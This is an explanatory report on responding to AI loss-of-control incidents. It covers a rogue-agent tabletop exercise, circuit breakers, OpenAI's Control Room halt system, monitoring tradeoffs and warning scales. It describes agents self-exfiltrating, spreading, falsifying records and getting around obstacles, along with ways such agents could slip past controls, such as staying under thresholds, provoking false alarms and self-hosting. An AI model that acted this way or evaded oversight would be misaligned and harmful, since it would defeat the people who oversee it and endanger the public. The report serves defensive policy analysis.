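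The players first learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. In the second half, set a week later, they got confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They did not communicate with anyone, and nobody knew their goals.

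In the first half, the players' choices depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

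The players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of vital services and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Defenders save time by starting such measures before attribution is complete. But fear of further attacks pushed the players toward more aggressive action while they were still uncertain.

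Many players thought that by the second half it might be almost impossible to respond effectively, so they mainly recommended preparation. They wanted experts who could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI system, probably with help from AI companies, and work out who had released it and whether the attack was an accident. They also wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care, and a detailed plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down selectively.

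Players in every run wanted a channel for discussing rogue AI with China, set up in advance. In one run they pointed out that the agents might have compromised ordinary phone and data networks, so officials would need another way to communicate. They could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

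The exercise shows what decision-makers would need to know better than it predicts what they would do. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts, and nine of the twelve in one run were junior. The designers also chose the one-week delay and then gave the players the right answer, so the exercise can't be used to estimate how long attribution would take. In July, attribution took OpenAI nine days, even though the agents were its own.

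### Automatic stops and authorized escalation

Once defenders know what they face, someone still has to decide to act. Gruetzemacher proposes two ways to make that decision, one for when people lost control by accident and one for when an AI is deliberately working against them.

Accidents can happen when AI systems react to each other faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a stock market crash. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which automatically cut the connection when activity passes a preset limit. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, power grids disconnect when their frequency drifts, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down. After a stop, people can investigate before switching everything back on. A single site might limit how quickly its agents can act or require a person to approve certain steps. Governments could agree in advance on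 stops that work across several countries.

An adversary would study a circuit breaker and try to stay just below the limit that triggers it. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends responding to a hostile AI in escalating steps. People authorize each step, and more senior officials approve the harsher ones. Each measure stays in place until defenders have verified that it worked. Escalation is slower than a circuit breaker and needs national security legal authority, whereas companies could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty.

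Speed matters most in what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", the short period after a capable AI has escaped its developer's control but before it has spread to enough machines to survive the loss of a few. If defenders spend this period waiting for signatures, they may face a much harder problem later.

It may also be unclear whether an incident is an accident or the work of a hostile AI. The July attack began as an accident of training and testing, but the agents kept looking for ways around obstacles, as an adversary would. A sensible compromise is to stop the agents automatically but let only people restart them, because an automatic restart would be harmless after an accident but would let a hostile AI resume its work.

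Whether a stop should be automatic depends largely on how much harm a false alarm would do. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is genuine, *L* the harm that agents would do while people decide, and *C* the harm from a needless stop. An automatic stop is better on average if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If only one alarm in a hundred is genuine, the harm from waiting has to be more than 99 times the harm from a needless stop. That could easily be true of pausing a training run for half an hour. It usually would not be true of cutting off a region's electricity, and Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for such drastic measures. An automatic stop with an extremely high threshold might still be justified for an emergency so severe that people may no longer be able to give the order.

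American politicians disagree about who should decide to stop a dangerous AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the secretary of homeland security order such a system slowed or shut down. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to the companies, but another senator blocked it in September. A company can act sooner because it sees its own alerts first, but it loses money when it stops its own systems. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom directed state officials by executive order to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. Two days later, the automatic stop at OpenAI failed, which is a good argument for such checks.

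### OpenAI's 35-second halt

By November 2026, OpenAI had built a faster way to stop research jobs that use its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every such job and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

An agent has to send the model a request for each new step. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the servers check at each request whether the job still has permission to run. If staff or an automated monitor has canceled the job, the servers refuse the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers briefly store the results of recent permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it covers until it is working again. Gruetzemacher recommends the same principle for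 circuit breakers, so that disabling one cuts the agents off instead of freeing them.

Executing a halt faster does not shorten the stages before it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the job. A response that used all of the allowed time would take just over an hour, and the halt itself would account for about 1% of that. The September incident suggests that people can miss these deadlines. If that alert was among the most serious, stopping the run took five times as long as the rule allowed.

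Control Room can stop only agents that depend on OpenAI's research servers for their next step. An agent that is self-hosted or has switched to another company's model sends no requests that OpenAI could refuse. OpenAI's public products run on separate systems with their own emergency procedures. Programs that an agent has already started elsewhere may keep running after the agent is stopped.

The fastest method therefore works against the agents that were already easiest to stop. Against a self-hosted population, execution still takes as long as persuading hosting companies, machine owners and courts in several countries. Defenders can shorten this by making agreements before an emergency, for example with hosting companies on a trusted contact and the standard of evidence they need to act at once.

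### Defensive AI and false alarms

People cannot read everything thousands of agents write, so at least the early stages of detection must be automatic. In OpenAI's monitoring system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning and can page staff. OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

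The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI did not reveal what share of its computing it monitors, so the total computing power it uses for monitoring is unknown. Defenders outside an AI company may also have much less information. A hospital under attack by an agent can see the traffic on its network, but not what is happening inside the model.

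Checking every token makes false alarms a serious problem. A detector that was wrong once in a million tokens would raise 1,000 false alarms for every billion tokens, far too many for staff to investigate within half an hour each. Using several stages helps because later, more careful checks can dismiss most of the alarms before they reach staff.

Combining monitors involves a tradeoff between false alarms and missed agents. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of rogue agents and wrongly flag 1% of other agents, and their mistakes are independent. If either monitor can stop an agent, together they stop 99% of rogue agents and about 2% of the others. If both must flag an agent to stop it, they stop only 81% of rogue agents but just 0.01% of the others. Two copies of the same model would make many of the same mistakes, so adding a second copy would help much less than in this example.

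Rogue agents could also cause false alarms on purpose. After enough of these, staff might start ignoring the alerts or raise the threshold for triggering them. If a circuit breaker shuts everything down when it fails, an attacker can cause a shutdown by breaking it. OpenAI may be willing to lose a few hours of research this way, but a hospital or power company could not accept the same risk.

The defending AI might also be untrustworthy, especially if it runs on the same model as the rogue agents. Limiting what it can do reduces the danger. An AI that can only pause its own company's jobs will cause some delay if it makes a mistake or changes sides, whereas a hunter/killer AI with permission to break into other people's computers could do enormous damage.

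### The detection gap

None of these measures can begin until someone or something notices a problem, so better containment is of limited use against agents that nobody has noticed. In December 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, published *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026). Verma notes that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their agents after that summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

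The 12-minute alert in September seems to count against this, since OpenAI was much slower to stop that agent than to detect it. But published delays come only from incidents that someone noticed, so they make detection look better than it is. Even in the July case, the outside investigators were slow to discover that agents had falsified some records. Detection is probably weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can modify and run without being monitored. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns of this and adds that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects the danger.

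RAND also found that AI companies' safety policies set no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The institute where Verma works has proposed a warning scale that could help provide one. The scale draws on how intelligence agencies watch for signs of a coming attack. It tracks seven kinds of behavior, some of which have already appeared in experiments or real use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Something Mysterious Is Happening*.

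The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a scale on which level 2 covers isolated incidents in production, meaning ordinary use outside tests. At level 3, several incidents follow the same pattern. Signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. By level 5, attempts to correct the AI no longer work. The July attack is hard to place on this scale because it did real harm to another company but began in a test.

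A scale that depends on a pattern of incidents suits a danger that builds up slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* about the report argues that loss of control would probably not happen overnight, and borrows Hemingway's description of going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." Even during the gradual part, if companies take two or three months to disclose incidents, as in the Philadelphia and Medicare cases, outsiders who rely on those disclosures will see a warning level that is two or three months old. In that time, a population that doubled every two days would double at least 30 times unless it ran out of computers first.
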